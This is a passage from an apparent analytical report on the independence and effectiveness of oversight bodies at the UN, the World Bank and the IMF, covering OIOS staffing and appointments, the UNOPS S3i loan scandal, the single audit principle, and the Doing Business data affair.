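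His reason was administrative. Ndiaye had commissioned outside reviews of the office's audit, evaluation and investigation work, and a final review of the whole office was to follow. An Assembly committee had recommended doing the reviews one after another, which delayed the final report beyond the end of her term. The United Nations note argued that an extension would let her carry out the reviewers' recommendations and give the office continuity. It also credited her with managing an unprecedented rise in reports of misconduct.

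None of this is unreasonable, but almost any head of an office has unfinished business after five years. A single term is meant to ensure that the head never needs another favor from the Secretary-General. If the head can ask for an extension, the Secretary-General has a favor to offer. Nothing suggests that the request influenced the UNRWA investigation or any other case, but outsiders have no way to check, and a fixed term is supposed to make checking unnecessary.

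An OIOS (2025) organization chart dated February 28 still showed Ndiaye in charge, four months after her original term had ended. On April 11 the Assembly adopted *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which restated that the term is five years and non-renewable and asked the Secretary-General to follow the founding resolution fully "in future appointments". This seems to have been a mild rebuke that left the existing arrangement in place. The Assembly will next review the office at its eighty-fourth session, which begins in 2029.

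The Assembly completed its five-year review before the final outside assessment had started. OIOS was still recruiting for the assessment panel in January 2026, according to its *Consultant, Independent Assessment Panel*. The panel was to take six months and cover the office's funding, vacant posts, reporting and "systems contributing to preserving independence and objectivity". These are the right subjects, but the panel was to deliver its report to the head of OIOS, so the office under assessment would be the first to read it. At the IMF, by contrast, the Executive Board commissions the outside reviews of the evaluation office.

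The timetable also weakened the argument for the extension. Even if the panel had finished on time, Ndiaye would have had only a few months to act on its advice before October 24, 2026, the end of the extension Guterres had requested. By then the search for her successor was under way, with applications due on July 28, according to the United Nations' vacancy notice, *OIOS*. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so the next Secretary-General will have to work for years with someone Guterres had the first chance to choose.

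### More cases and fewer posts

The next head will take over an office that is receiving more complaints each year. It received 1,765 cases in 2023, 1,848 in 2024 and a record 2,051 in 2025, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). The office expected another increase in 2026, partly because job cuts and reorganizations tend to produce complaints.

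Most misconduct reports never become OIOS investigations. In the year to June 2025, the office received 1,036 reports of misconduct outside peacekeeping. It assigned 23 percent for investigation and sent about half to other offices or organizations, according to its *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025). A rise in reports is not necessarily a bad sign, since during the oil-for-food programme the concern was that there were so few.

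The investigators reduced the average time to complete an investigation by almost four months, to 11.4 months in mid-2025, and then to 10.6. The backlog still grew because new cases arrived faster than they could close old ones. For 2026, the office expected to open 131 investigations under its regular budget and complete 96, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025). That forecast predated the latest cuts.

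Delays do most harm in cases of sexual exploitation and abuse, where victims may move away or give up. The office aimed to finish 80 percent of these investigations within six months but managed 9 percent in 2024. According to the Committee for Programme and Coordination's *Draft report* (2025), delegates who discussed the figure in May 2025 called it "alarming" and asked how the UN would regain victims' trust.

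One delegation, unnamed in the record, said instead that OIOS spent too much effort on sexual harassment without curbing it, and too little on fraud and corruption, which cost member states money. The figures give this some support. Of the 176 investigations that OIOS completed in the Secretariat in the year to June 2025, 39 concerned procurement or fraud by the UN's partners, while 135 fell under "organizational culture", a heading that covers many kinds of misconduct. Since the Procurement Task Force closed, the UN has had no comparable team for large contracts. But the delegation was asking OIOS to choose between two kinds of case because the budget set by member states was too small to pursue both properly.

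After a 2023 analysis found critical gaps in staffing at the OIOS investigations division, the General Assembly approved additional positions. The 2025 budget proposal raised the division's regular funding by $1.5 million, or 22 percent, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2024), but the new jobs were to be temporary. In August 2025, OIOS reported that it had been unable to fill most of them because the UN had restricted hiring to save cash.

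Member states that pay late or not at all cause much of this shortage, and a UN accounting rule made it worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to return unspent appropriations to its members as credits, even if members had never paid the money. If the Assembly approved $100 million and members paid only $80 million, the UN could spend no more than $80 million and then had to credit members with the missing $20 million against later bills. On June 30, 2026, the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns only money it has, according to Xinhua's *UN chief welcomes General Assembly vote on budget rule* (2026).

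Meanwhile, Guterres had proposed cuts under a reform program called UN80. His revised budget for 2026 would reduce regular spending by 15.1 percent and posts by 18.8 percent compared with 2025, according to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates, responds to UN80 Initiative*. The cuts also affected OIOS. The table shows OIOS posts under the peacekeeping support account, which was to supply almost half of the office's money in 2026.

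| Part of OIOS | Original 2025–26 budget | After the UN80 cuts | Proposed for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 69 | 58 | 60 |
| Inspection and evaluation | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Investigations | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Support | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 127 | 129 |

The two posts added for 2026–27 are for a new mission in Haiti. Funding under this account would fall by 11.7 percent, to $30.3 million. OIOS does not appear to have been singled out, since the Secretariat as a whole was losing a larger share of its regular posts. But the need for oversight does not shrink at the same rate as the organization, because fewer staff remain to check each other's work and catch false invoices.

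### What the cuts leave unexamined

The auditors aim to cover every high risk within three years and every medium risk within five. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee thinks they may no longer be meeting either target. The auditors had planned 55 peacekeeping audits for 2025–26 but now expect to complete 45, and 41 the next year.

The evaluators were short of staff even before the cuts. They wanted to evaluate each of the Secretariat's 162 subprograms once every eight years, or about 20 a year. A team of two can complete about 1.33 evaluations a year, so this would take 30 people. In 2024 the Independent Audit Advisory Committee reported that the division had about half that many. The division planned nine assignments for 2025 and has given priority to 93 subprograms it considers riskier.

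A more worrying decision concerns the UN80 reforms. OIOS told the committee that in 2026 it would redirect audits away from some functions about to be merged or restructured, to give managers "space to focus" on the changes, and would return in 2027. This makes some sense, because auditing a department that is about to disappear may waste effort. But reorganizations are also when responsibilities become unclear and experienced staff leave. The committee warned that these areas could develop new risks and recommended that OIOS keep watching them.

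The episode resembles the auditors' decision not to examine the oil-for-food contracts. Nobody outside the office could object in time in the 1990s, but here the advisory committee objected in a public report to the Assembly.

The committee said it remained concerned that the office lacked the resources for its investigations, and that this could erode accountability across the UN. It nevertheless supported the reduced budget "under the circumstances". It could do little more, because it advises on the budget and cannot make member states pay their dues.

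### Appointments and money

The Secretary-General has mostly influenced OIOS through appointments. One Secretary-General could not tell Ahlenius what to investigate, but he could withhold approval of her chief investigator, and his successor could ask to extend Ndiaye's term. This kind of control is at least visible, because a blocked appointment involves a specific person, and Ahlenius was able to describe hers publicly, although only as she was leaving. It is also fairly simple to remedy. The Assembly could let the head of OIOS fill the office's senior posts under the UN's normal recruitment rules, with a deadline for any objection from the Secretary-General, and it could refuse all extensions.

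Member states have more influence through money, and that influence is much harder to trace. A government that dislikes an investigation can oppose the renewal of a temporary team, as Russia reportedly did, but the office also loses investigators when governments that do not object to its work pay late. A late payment by the United States or China, the two largest contributors, affects every part of the Secretariat, including its investigators, whether or not the government intends it.

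In its 2025 report to the General Assembly, OIOS said that most of its newly approved investigator positions were still unfilled. It did not count this as interference, and reported "no inappropriate limitations of scope" on its work or independence.

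## External auditors and the UNOPS investment losses, 2018–2026

External auditors depend less on the Secretary-General and the Secretariat's finances than OIOS does, because they come from outside the organization and report to its member states. They certified the accounts of the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) every year while it lent $58.8 million to one businessman's companies, which later defaulted.

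### The Board of Auditors

The General Assembly set up the UN Board of Auditors in 1946 to audit the accounts and management of the UN and its funds and programmes. The Board has three members, each the head of a national audit office whose staff carry out the audits. Members serve six years and cannot serve two terms in a row, according to the United Nations' *Appointment of a member of the Board of Auditors*. One member is replaced every two years.

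The current members of the UN Board of Auditors are the audit offices of France (until June 2028), Brazil (until June 2030) and Indonesia, which replaced China on July 1, 2026. The head of the French office chairs the Board in 2026, according to the Board's *Ms. Amélie de Montchalin*. Governments put forward their own audit offices, the UN General Assembly's budget committee recommends one, and the Assembly appoints it. The committee chose Indonesia by acclamation, according to shibgotulhaq's *Indonesia Elected as Member of UN Board of Auditors for 2026–2032 Term*.

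Many UN agencies outside the Secretariat choose their own auditors. The United Nations' *Panel Members and Organizations Audited* lists, for example, India's audit office as the auditor of the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Germany's as the auditor of the World Food Programme. The World Bank and the IMF hire private accounting firms. These firms do not work for any government, but they have a commercial interest in keeping their clients.

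### What an audit opinion certifies

An audit opinion is the auditors' judgment on an organization's yearly financial statements. The best result is an "unqualified" opinion, meaning the auditors have no reservations. In the UN's standard wording, the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the organization's financial position, performance and cash flows under international accounting standards. "Material" means large enough to mislead a reader. The auditors test only a sample of transactions, so they cannot vouch for any particular project.

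The audit opinion also covers only how an organization has recorded its decisions, not whether they were wise. An agency that makes an unsecured $10 million loan to an inexperienced company can receive an unqualified opinion if it records the loan correctly and makes a reasonable allowance for default. If the company defaults the next year, the agency can receive another unqualified opinion as long as it records the loss correctly.

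The accounts of UNOPS show how little a clean audit opinion can mean. UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) describes the unqualified opinion on its 2024 accounts as the thirteenth in a row. UNOPS therefore received unqualified opinions for every year in which it made the loans behind its investment losses, and for the year in which the borrowers defaulted.

The Board of Auditors also writes a longer report on how an organization manages its money, with recommendations. The auditors can use it to criticize a risky scheme, but they cannot stop a payment or discipline anyone. At UNOPS, those decisions were up to management and an Executive Board of 36 governments, which also supervises two other UN agencies.

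A clean audit opinion can draw attention away from the auditors' longer report. In November 2025, UNOPS's management suggested that the Executive Board "welcome" the latest clean opinion. The same document listed 34 recommendations that the auditors still considered open, 23 of them new. Several concerned a project identified only as "Project A", over which UNOPS was in dispute with a partner. UNOPS had hired outside lawyers to estimate what it might owe, and its internal auditors had begun to look for misconduct.

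### How UNOPS became an investor

UNOPS manages construction, purchasing and other projects for governments and UN agencies, and is funded by the fees it charges them. It built up a large reserve from these fees and used part of it for Sustainable Investments in Infrastructure and Innovation (S3i), a scheme meant to attract private investors to projects in poorer countries. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, $58.8 million of the $63 million lent through S3i went to a single group, Sustainable Housing Solutions (SHS), and related companies. Devex's *What went wrong with UNOPS ambitious impact investing initiative* reported that SHS was to develop plans for more than a million homes.

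The companies were connected to David Kendrick, a British businessman. UNOPS also allocated $3.3 million to We Are The Ocean, a campaign group his daughter had founded.

The fullest public account of the affair is *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), a ruling by the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears UN staff disputes. Vitaly Vanshelboim, the deputy head of UNOPS and later the head of S3i, found and recommended the deals. In July 2017 Kendrick had agreed to sponsor the tennis career of Vanshelboim's youngest son, who wrote to his father that "I'm not even a good tennis player yet". In January 2018 Vanshelboim signed an agreement to advise Kendrick in return for interest-free loans of up to $500,000 a year, which he would not have to repay until he left the UN.

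The UN calculated that Vanshelboim and his family had received at least $3.1 million in benefits. He disputed some of the amounts but admitted that he had not disclosed the arrangements. In March 2019 he had written in a note for the files that he knew of no "real or perceived conflicts of interest" between SHS and UNOPS staff.

UNOPS's internal committee for reviewing such deals was a weak check. Vanshelboim supervised most of its members, who had little experience with complex investments and did not bring in experts. Several told investigators that he put them under extreme time pressure. When colleagues asked him to explain how S3i chose its partners, he called the exercise "unnecessary and borderline humiliating".

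The executive director, Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian government minister, had the final say. Many people at UNOPS credited Vanshelboim with saving it from bankruptcy in the 2000s and called him "Mr. UNOPS". Faremo told investigators that she had trusted him and was "never deep in the operational details". The loans were unsecured. The housing projects were planned for Kenya, Ghana and Pakistan, but UNOPS's current chief financial officer testified that "not even a single house was built".

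### Warnings before the scandal

The Board of Auditors discussed the investments in its report on the 2020 accounts, if not earlier. That report came out in mid-2021, too late to prevent loans that UNOPS had agreed to in 2019.

External audit is slow by design. The chair of the UN Board of Auditors (2025) sent the auditors' report on the 2024 accounts to the General Assembly on July 23, 2025. UNOPS wrote its reply in November, for an Executive Board meeting in February 2026. A loan made in January 2024 could therefore have been two years old by the time the Executive Board discussed the auditors' findings on it.

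UNOPS's senior managers ordered their own audits in 2021. Vanshelboim told colleagues that he owned no shares in SHS and had "no incentive to prop up them or anybody else". Faremo later said that even after these audits and an investigation into the Kendrick companies, nobody had suspected Vanshelboim.

OIOS suspected him and began investigating well before the press took up the story. Its investigators interviewed him on December 7, 2021, after receiving information that Kendrick had paid some of his personal expenses. By March 2022 they were also asking whether he had given Kendrick's companies exclusive access to S3i's money in return.

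The public learned of the problem in the spring of 2022, when a former UN employee described it in a series of blog posts. The companies defaulted on April 7, owing $63.6 million including interest and fees. That month Devex revealed the housing investments, as it recounts in *An inside look at the UNOPS scandal*. OIOS finished its investigation report on May 3, and Faremo resigned the same month. In June UNOPS agreed on measures with its Executive Board, and in July it froze all S3i investments it had not already committed to, according to UNOPS. Finland had given S3i about €10 million and hosted its office. It suspended its core funding to UN agencies while it examined how they managed risk, according to Devex's *Finland freezes funding to UN agencies in wake of UNOPS scandal*.

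### Who was responsible for the delay

At least a year passed between the auditors' report and the freeze. Most of the blame belongs to management, which could have stopped new investments at any time and knew more about the loans than anyone outside UNOPS. Vanshelboim hid his own interest in the deals, but the danger of lending almost the whole fund, unsecured, to one group was clear without knowing that. The tribunal observed that Faremo's deference to him might make her liable for the losses too.

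The Executive Board shares the blame. Its members could read the auditors' reports and could have asked for a freeze before the scandal. They agreed on measures with management within about two months of the press reports, which suggests that their earlier inaction was due more to a lack of urgency than to a lack of power.

An earlier freeze would have protected the money left in the fund but would not have recovered what had already been lent. The best time to prevent the loss was before UNOPS signed the agreements, when the only check was a committee full of Vanshelboim's subordinates. The external auditors could have seen the lack of security and the reliance on one borrower only after UNOPS had paid out the money, and they could not have seen the private payments in its accounts.

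### The outside reviews and the reforms

The Executive Board commissioned two outside reviews, including the accounting firm KPMG's *Third party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms*. UNOPS closed the S3i office and strengthened its ethics and risk management. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, UNOPS reported in June 2025 that it had carried out about 96 percent of the reviewers' recommendations, and a further check by KPMG confirmed this. KPMG knew the subject well, but a different firm might have been more willing to question whether the original recommendations were right.

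UNOPS also abolished the committee that had approved the deals. Since May 2025, a new Portfolio Oversight Committee has followed the riskiest projects from start to finish, not only at approval. Perhaps more important, the Executive Board has approved a target of zero net revenue for 2026–2027 and a new method for calculating and distributing excess reserves. S3i was possible because UNOPS had surplus money that no client had asked it to spend, and a smaller surplus will leave its managers less to put into risky investments.

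### The tribunal ruling and the missing money

The Secretary-General dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, fined him a year's salary and ordered him to repay $63.6 million, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. Vanshelboim did not contest his dismissal, but he challenged the financial penalties, arguing that other people had approved the deals and that UNOPS had caused the loss by pulling out too early.

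On October 3, 2024, the UN Dispute Tribunal rejected both arguments because Vanshelboim had kept the essential fact from the people who approved the deals, and the companies had defaulted before UNOPS withdrew. The judges held him liable for the whole loss, though he could seek contributions from anyone else found responsible. They reduced the amount to the original $58.8 million because UNOPS could not argue that it should never have made the loans and still claim the interest on them.

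That reasoning arguably should have reduced the amount further. Kendrick's companies had paid UNOPS about $6.2 million in 2021, which the UN had counted toward interest and fees. If UNOPS was not entitled to interest, subtracting these payments from the principal would leave about $52.6 million.

Vanshelboim appealed. In October 2025 the UN Appeals Tribunal referred the case to its full bench and was still deliberating when the session ended, according to its *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025).

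One former official is unlikely to be able to repay such a sum. The UN has withheld the paperwork he needs to draw his pension, but this gives it only limited leverage. The UN's lawyers are leading the recovery effort, and the Executive Board has agreed to fund their work until the end of 2027. UNOPS's progress report of November 2025 describes this work as continuing and gives no amount recovered. By then, the Board of Auditors had called for recovery in its reports on three successive years, and UNOPS had postponed its target date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027.

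### The single audit principle

The UN does not allow governments that pay for its projects to respond to a case like this by sending in their own auditors. Under its "single audit principle", only the external auditors chosen by an organization's members may audit its accounts. The Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN, argues in *(Re)forming a More Modern Institution* that audits by individual governments "could become politically motivated".

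According to Miranda Hita's *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (2025), the legal basis is narrower than this suggests. He wrote it for the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates organizations across the UN system and reports to their governing bodies. The UN's financial rules make the external auditors "the sole judge" of whether to accept management's figures. UN lawyers have read the principle more broadly, as a ban on any outside audit, inspection, evaluation or investigation that the General Assembly has not authorized. But the resolution usually cited to support this reading concerns only outside reviews of OIOS, and in practice the UN has long accepted other kinds of review.

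The single audit principle determines who may audit, but it does not guarantee that the audit covers what a donor wants to know. Under American law, by contrast, a "single audit" of an organization that receives federal grants must cover those grants specifically and check whether the recipient obeyed their conditions. A UN audit opinion covers the organization as a whole, and the auditors might not examine any transactions from a particular donor's project.

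### How donors get around it

Donors obtain further oversight by requiring it in their funding agreements. They have strong bargaining power because compulsory dues supplied only about 20 percent of the UN system's revenue in 2023. Miranda Hita found seven kinds of donor request.

| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Audit | Auditors appointed by the European Union examine the records behind a sample of payments |
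| Evaluation | A donor carries out its own study of a project's results |
| Investigation | A donor asks for progress reports on open misconduct cases, or wants to join the investigation |
| Risk | A donor asks for the internal list of risks facing the whole organization |
| Programme monitoring | A donor sends its own missions and sets its own indicators |
| Financial reporting | A donor wants more frequent or more detailed accounts than others receive |
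| Entity-wide review | A donor assesses the organization's rules and systems before giving it money |

Such requests have grown since the Joint Inspection Unit last studied them in 2017. Many agreements refer to "reviews", "evaluations" or "other assessment measures" rather than investigations, but these could still turn into investigations. The US Congress has demanded almost unrestricted access to UN records. Some donors invite UN staff to report misconduct directly to them, and some can freeze their payments as soon as they hear of an allegation.

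Donors told Miranda Hita that they did not fully trust some organizations' internal oversight, because it was not independent enough, lacked resources or ignored their concerns. Almost half of the 28 organizations he covered did not publish their internal audits. The donors' complaints are reasonable, though many of these donors sit on the governing bodies that could fix the problems.

The extra checks are expensive. Almost 60 percent of the organizations said they lacked the staff to handle them, and donors often pay for their own consultants but not for the organization's time. Miranda Hita could not calculate the total cost because the organizations gave him little cost information and did not share many of their agreements. Some organizations reported benefits, such as better environmental safeguards and protection of personal data.

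Governing bodies often do not know what management has agreed to. None of the organizations seemed to have a system for telling its governing body about the most important conditions. The Board of Auditors examined 89 grant agreements for its report on the UN's 2021 accounts and found that 17 contained terms that did not fully comply with UN rules.

Investigations are the most sensitive area. Miranda Hita thought giving donors anything beyond anonymous, general or statistical information about a case would be incompatible with an organization's independence. Such a rule protects witnesses and people who may be innocent. Applied strictly, it would also have prevented OIOS from telling UNOPS's donors whom it was investigating in December 2021.

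### Protection from politics and its price

The members of the Board of Auditors are also state bodies, so governments audit the UN together under the single audit principle. When the Board reported on UNOPS's 2020 accounts in 2021, its members were the audit offices of China, Chile and Germany, whose governments have little reason to favor the same outcome. No office can serve two terms in a row, so none has to please voters to win immediate reelection. However, when a candidate is elected by acclamation, governments have little reason to ask how independent it is at home. The UNOPS case is a poor test of the auditors' independence from powerful states, because no major power is known to have defended the loans.

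Without the principle, a government that wanted to damage an agency could send auditors again and again, demand confidential files and publish whatever looked worst. Even well-meaning governments would ask for the same documents many times over.

In practice, the protection is weakest against the governments best able to abuse it. A large donor can insist on special access as a condition of its funding, while a small one must rely on the general audit. Miranda Hita proposes that internal auditors take donors' priorities into account and carry out the extra audits themselves, at the donors' expense, and that management report the main conditions to the governing body. This would be better than a strict ban or a private bargain with each donor, but it requires internal auditors to have the staff and independence that donors say they lack.

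Donor audits would probably not have prevented the losses at UNOPS. Most of them examine how a donor's own grant was spent, but the loans came from UNOPS's accumulated fees. Denmark, for example, had paid these fees but had given nothing to S3i, so an audit of Danish projects would not have covered the loans to Kendrick's companies.

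## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the bodies, including the external auditors of UNOPS, could stop a payment. The table rates each kind of body on its rules and powers, not its results. "Strong" means that managers or a few governments could not easily use that feature against the body. Under complaint investigation, the first two rows describe the head of the World Bank's new merged body, and the other rows describe the Inspection Panel.

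| Feature | Complaint investigation (Inspection Panel) | Policy evaluation (IEO) | Internal audit and investigation (OIOS) | External audit (UN Board of Auditors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Strong: the boards appoint, and can remove only for cause | Partial: the Board appoints, and can dismiss at any time | Partial: the Secretary-General appoints; removal needs cause and the Assembly's approval | Strong: the Assembly appoints a national audit office |
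| Term and later jobs | Strong: five years, no renewal, no later World Bank Group job | Partial: six years, a possible extra year, no later job on the Fund's regular staff | Partial: five years, but one Secretary-General sought an extension | Strong: six years, no consecutive terms |
| Budget | Strong: more than the Panel spends | Strong: outside management's budget process | Weak: part of the Secretary-General's proposals, and exposed to late dues | Strong: national audit offices supply the staff |
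| Power to start an inquiry | Weak: needs a complaint and the Board's approval | Partial: chooses topics, but must avoid interfering with current programs | Strong: any inquiry it thinks necessary | Partial: follows the yearly accounts |
| Access to documents | Strong: the Bank's files and staff, plus outside witnesses | Partial: exceptions include management's "zone of privacy" | Partial: UN papers, but not those that governments hold | Partial: tests a sample of transactions |
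| Publication | Partial: only after the Board has acted | Strong: the Board can prevent it only in exceptional circumstances | Partial: audits are online, but not full investigation reports | Strong: reports go to the Assembly and the public |
| Power to stop or change a decision | None | None | None | None |
| Follow-up | Weak: needs the Board's approval to check on action plans | Partial: the Fund's internal auditors track progress | Partial: keeps its own records, which managers have misreported | Partial: lists open recommendations each year |

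Member states have done more to protect the people who write the reports than to make sure the reports have an effect. But the ratings are a poor guide to performance. OIOS has the widest freedom to start an inquiry, yet its auditors did not examine the oil-for-food contracts, while the Panel, which has the least, produced the reports on Qinghai and Albania. One likely reason is that an office that can choose its subjects can also avoid them. The Panel must respond to each complaint, and complainants bring evidence and know what it should examine. External auditors rate well partly because their main task, certifying accounts, threatens few people.

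Researchers have had the same difficulty inferring behavior from rules. *The politics of evaluation in international organizations* (Eckhard and Jankauskas, 2019) compares how much influence different parties could have over evaluators through control of resources such as the agenda, staff and budget. This measures potential influence, which governments or managers may not use.

Lall's *Making Global Governance Accountable* has the broadest data, scoring 52 international institutions for each year from 1960 to 2018. An institution could earn up to five points for evaluation: one each for having an evaluation unit, the unit's independence from the secretariat, publication, a required response from management, and follow-up. Lall scored complaints bodies and misconduct investigators in a similar way. Institutions that were strong on one kind of accountability tended to be strong on the others,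 with an average correlation of 0.51.

There are exceptions, such as the IMF, which has a strong evaluation office but no complaints body. Lall's scores are useful for tracking the spread of these bodies, but they don't measure independence from member states or the power to stop a decision. An evaluation office could therefore get the top score even if the governments on its board could dismiss its director at will.

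### The Doing Business affair

None of the four kinds of body is well suited to judging the head of an organization. Of the four examples in the table, only OIOS investigates individuals, and it works under the Secretary-General's authority. In 2020 and 2021 the World Bank and the IMF had to handle accusations against people at this level.

The accusations concerned *Doing Business*, the World Bank's yearly ranking of 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about the ranking. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads*, Narendra Modi campaigned for reelection on India's rising score, and the Bank used the index to set terms or targets for $15 billion in loans.

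In June 2020, members of the team that compiled the World Bank's Doing Business ranking told managers that someone had tampered with the data. Management paused the next edition and asked the Bank's internal auditors to investigate. The Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) records that the auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so. They had not reported it earlier because they feared retaliation.

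The Bank then corrected the rankings. China should have fallen from 78th to 85th in the edition published in October 2017, and Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy in the October 2019 edition, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

The internal auditors' job was to test the controls over the data, not to judge individuals. But according to the World Bank (2021), the staff's complaints also raised questions about the conduct of former Board officials. The Bank's ethics office began an inquiry, and in January 2021 the Bank hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, to continue it and report to the Board. An outside firm had a better chance of getting staff to talk. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who managed the team in 2019, had told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find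 out if anyone complained about him.

According to the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in 2017, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's ranking. After a draft showed China falling to 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to check how adding Hong Kong's data to China's would affect its ranking.

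Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's second-in-command, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked the team to test another method. When that failed too, Djankov, her adviser at the time, worked with the team's leaders to change three data points, which returned China to 78th. She later thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. They attributed the Saudi changes to Djankov and found no evidence that the president's office or the Board was involved.

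By the time the firm reported in September 2021, Georgieva was managing director of the IMF. She said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). Her lawyer argued that the firm had denied her a chance to respond to the accusations, which the firm disputed (Euronews, 2021). In *Coup Attempt Against IMF Managing Director Georgieva*, the economist Stiglitz (2021) questioned the motive, arguing that China was the most eager supporter of the capital increase and that the United States was the one holding back. He also noted that Shanta Devarajan, the director in charge of the ranking, denied being pressured.

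The evidence that staff changed China's data improperly is strong, because two earlier reviews inside the Bank had reached the same conclusion. The evidence about Georgieva is weaker. As the Center for Global Development acknowledged, the firm never claimed she told anyone to falsify data. It inferred her responsibility from the sequence of events and disputed testimony. Some evidence may also have been lost, since the Bank wipes employees' phones when they leave.

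The Center for Global Development also asked why the report never named David Malpass, who was president both when the Saudi data changed and during the investigation. It saw no case for accusing him, but asked whether the firm had interviewed him or read his emails.

Georgieva's future then depended on the governments that had appointed her. The IMF's Board held eight meetings, including two long discussions with the law firm and two with her, according to MercoPress (2021). According to Shalal and Lawder, in *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims*, France and other European governments supported her and wanted a quick decision before the annual meetings, while the United States and Japan pressed for a fuller review. China and Russia also supported her (Dembowski, 2021).

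On October 11, 2021, the IMF's Board declared its full confidence in the Managing Director because the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. The United States accepted this but said it would evaluate any new facts, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021).

The Board had good reason not to remove someone on disputed inferences. But "conclusively" is a demanding standard of proof for withdrawing confidence in an official, and the directors applied it to evidence that another organization had collected. The European governments also had an interest in keeping a European in the post.

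The following June, the IMF (2022) announced that staff could take complaints of undue influence by management or the Board to the Fund's ombudsperson and mediator. It also promised to review the ethics rules for management and the Board. Staff gained a safer way to complain, but the announcement created no independent body to judge a managing director.

### Findings and what followed

Most of these bodies had more control over their findings than over what their organizations did about them. The Panel exposed the deception over Albania, but nobody established who was to blame. The IEO's report on Greece led to no new procedures against political pressure, and the Fund had not changed its lending criteria in response to the IEO's report on Argentina by the time it lent to the country again. UNOPS's external auditors wrote about its risky investments at least a year before it froze them. The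 Cambodian microfinance case is the clearest example, because the Board rejected the CAO's main finding.

The Inspection Panel had more effect than most of these bodies, as its report helped to end the World Bank's role in Qinghai. The oil-for-food auditors had less independence than most, even in their findings. Organizations usually investigate employees before dismissing them, but UNRWA dismissed employees before OIOS had investigated them.

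Findings of personal corruption also tended to have consequences. Sanjaya Bahel went to prison, and a tribunal held Vitaly Vanshelboim liable for the losses at UNOPS. Courts and tribunals could act on such findings, and no government had to change a policy or give up a project. In the *Doing Business* affair, the Bank corrected the data and ended the publication, but Georgieva kept her post despite the accusations.

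### How people obstructed the work

Missing, late or misleading information often obstructed oversight. Managers misled the Panel over Albania, the IEO had to wait for papers on Greece, and Vanshelboim hid his private dealings from his colleagues at UNOPS. *Doing Business* staff kept quiet for more than two years. Israel kept the originals of its evidence against UNRWA employees, which limited what OIOS could prove.

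In the other cases, the investigators had most of the information they needed or could have obtained it. The Panel had good access in the Qinghai case, and so did the IEO in its work on Argentina. Benon Sevan obstructed the oil-for-food auditors by refusing them money, Ban Ki-moon's office blocked the appointment of OIOS's chief investigator, and the Board overruled the CAO on Cambodia only after the investigation was complete.

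Managers usually control the files, so withholding information is often their easiest form of obstruction. Governments can use their control over mandates, budgets and votes instead. Stronger rights to documents would have helped the IEO with Greece but not the Cambodian borrowers.

### The backing of major shareholders

Qinghai fits the claim that a finding has effect when a major shareholder already wants it, since the United States had opposed the loan before the Panel investigated. Greece and Argentina also fit the claim, because major shareholders had supported both loans and the IEO's criticism did little to limit political pressure on later loans.

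But a major shareholder's support was not always enough. The United States backed the Panel over Albania, yet the Bank's action plan gave the families no compensation. The IMF's two largest members were uneasy about Georgieva, but she stayed. In the UNRWA case, the American inspector general's office wanted OIOS to investigate more widely and eventually did that work itself.

UNOPS is a different kind of exception, because no major power is known to have had a stake in the loans and the agency still changed course after the scandal broke. The Bahel case was also mainly about one official's corruption, and a court decided it. The claim cannot be tested in the oil-for-food case, because the auditors reported nothing about kickbacks, or in the Cambodia case, because the directors' individual votes are not public.

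A major shareholder's backing therefore seems close to necessary when a government or an organization's leaders would lose something important because of a finding, but it is not sufficient.

The source of that backing also matters. Lall found that institutions were more likely to adopt accountability mechanisms when many international campaign groups and other non-governmental organizations worked on the same issues. Groups based in the institution's five most powerful member states accounted for about half of this relationship. His data don't cover why governments act on the mechanisms' findings, but something similar may have happened over Qinghai, where a Washington campaign group filed the complaint and members of Congress later took up the issue. If so, the American position resulted partly from the same campaign that led to the investigation.

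### Changes to the rules

Organizations often changed their rules after a scandal, but not always to punish the body that had exposed it. Two cases come closest to retaliation. After the Cambodian investigation, the Board closed a whole category of complaints to the CAO. The UN's Procurement Task Force shut down after angering Russia and Singapore, although the UN had always meant it to be temporary.

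In the other cases, the changes were neutral or helped the accountability body. After its report on Greece, the IEO got a clearer right to documents. The evaluation of the Argentine loan left the IEO's powers much as they were. The Bank strengthened its environment department after Qinghai and checked its appraisal documents after Albania, without reducing the Panel's powers in either case. UNOPS tightened control over its managers and left the external auditors' role alone. OIOS gained an advisory committee after the oil-for-food inquiry, but that inquiry had embarrassed OIOS itself. After the UNRWA investigation, the General Assembly only restated the term limit for the head of OIOS. The IMF gave its staff new ways to complain after the *Doing Business* affair.

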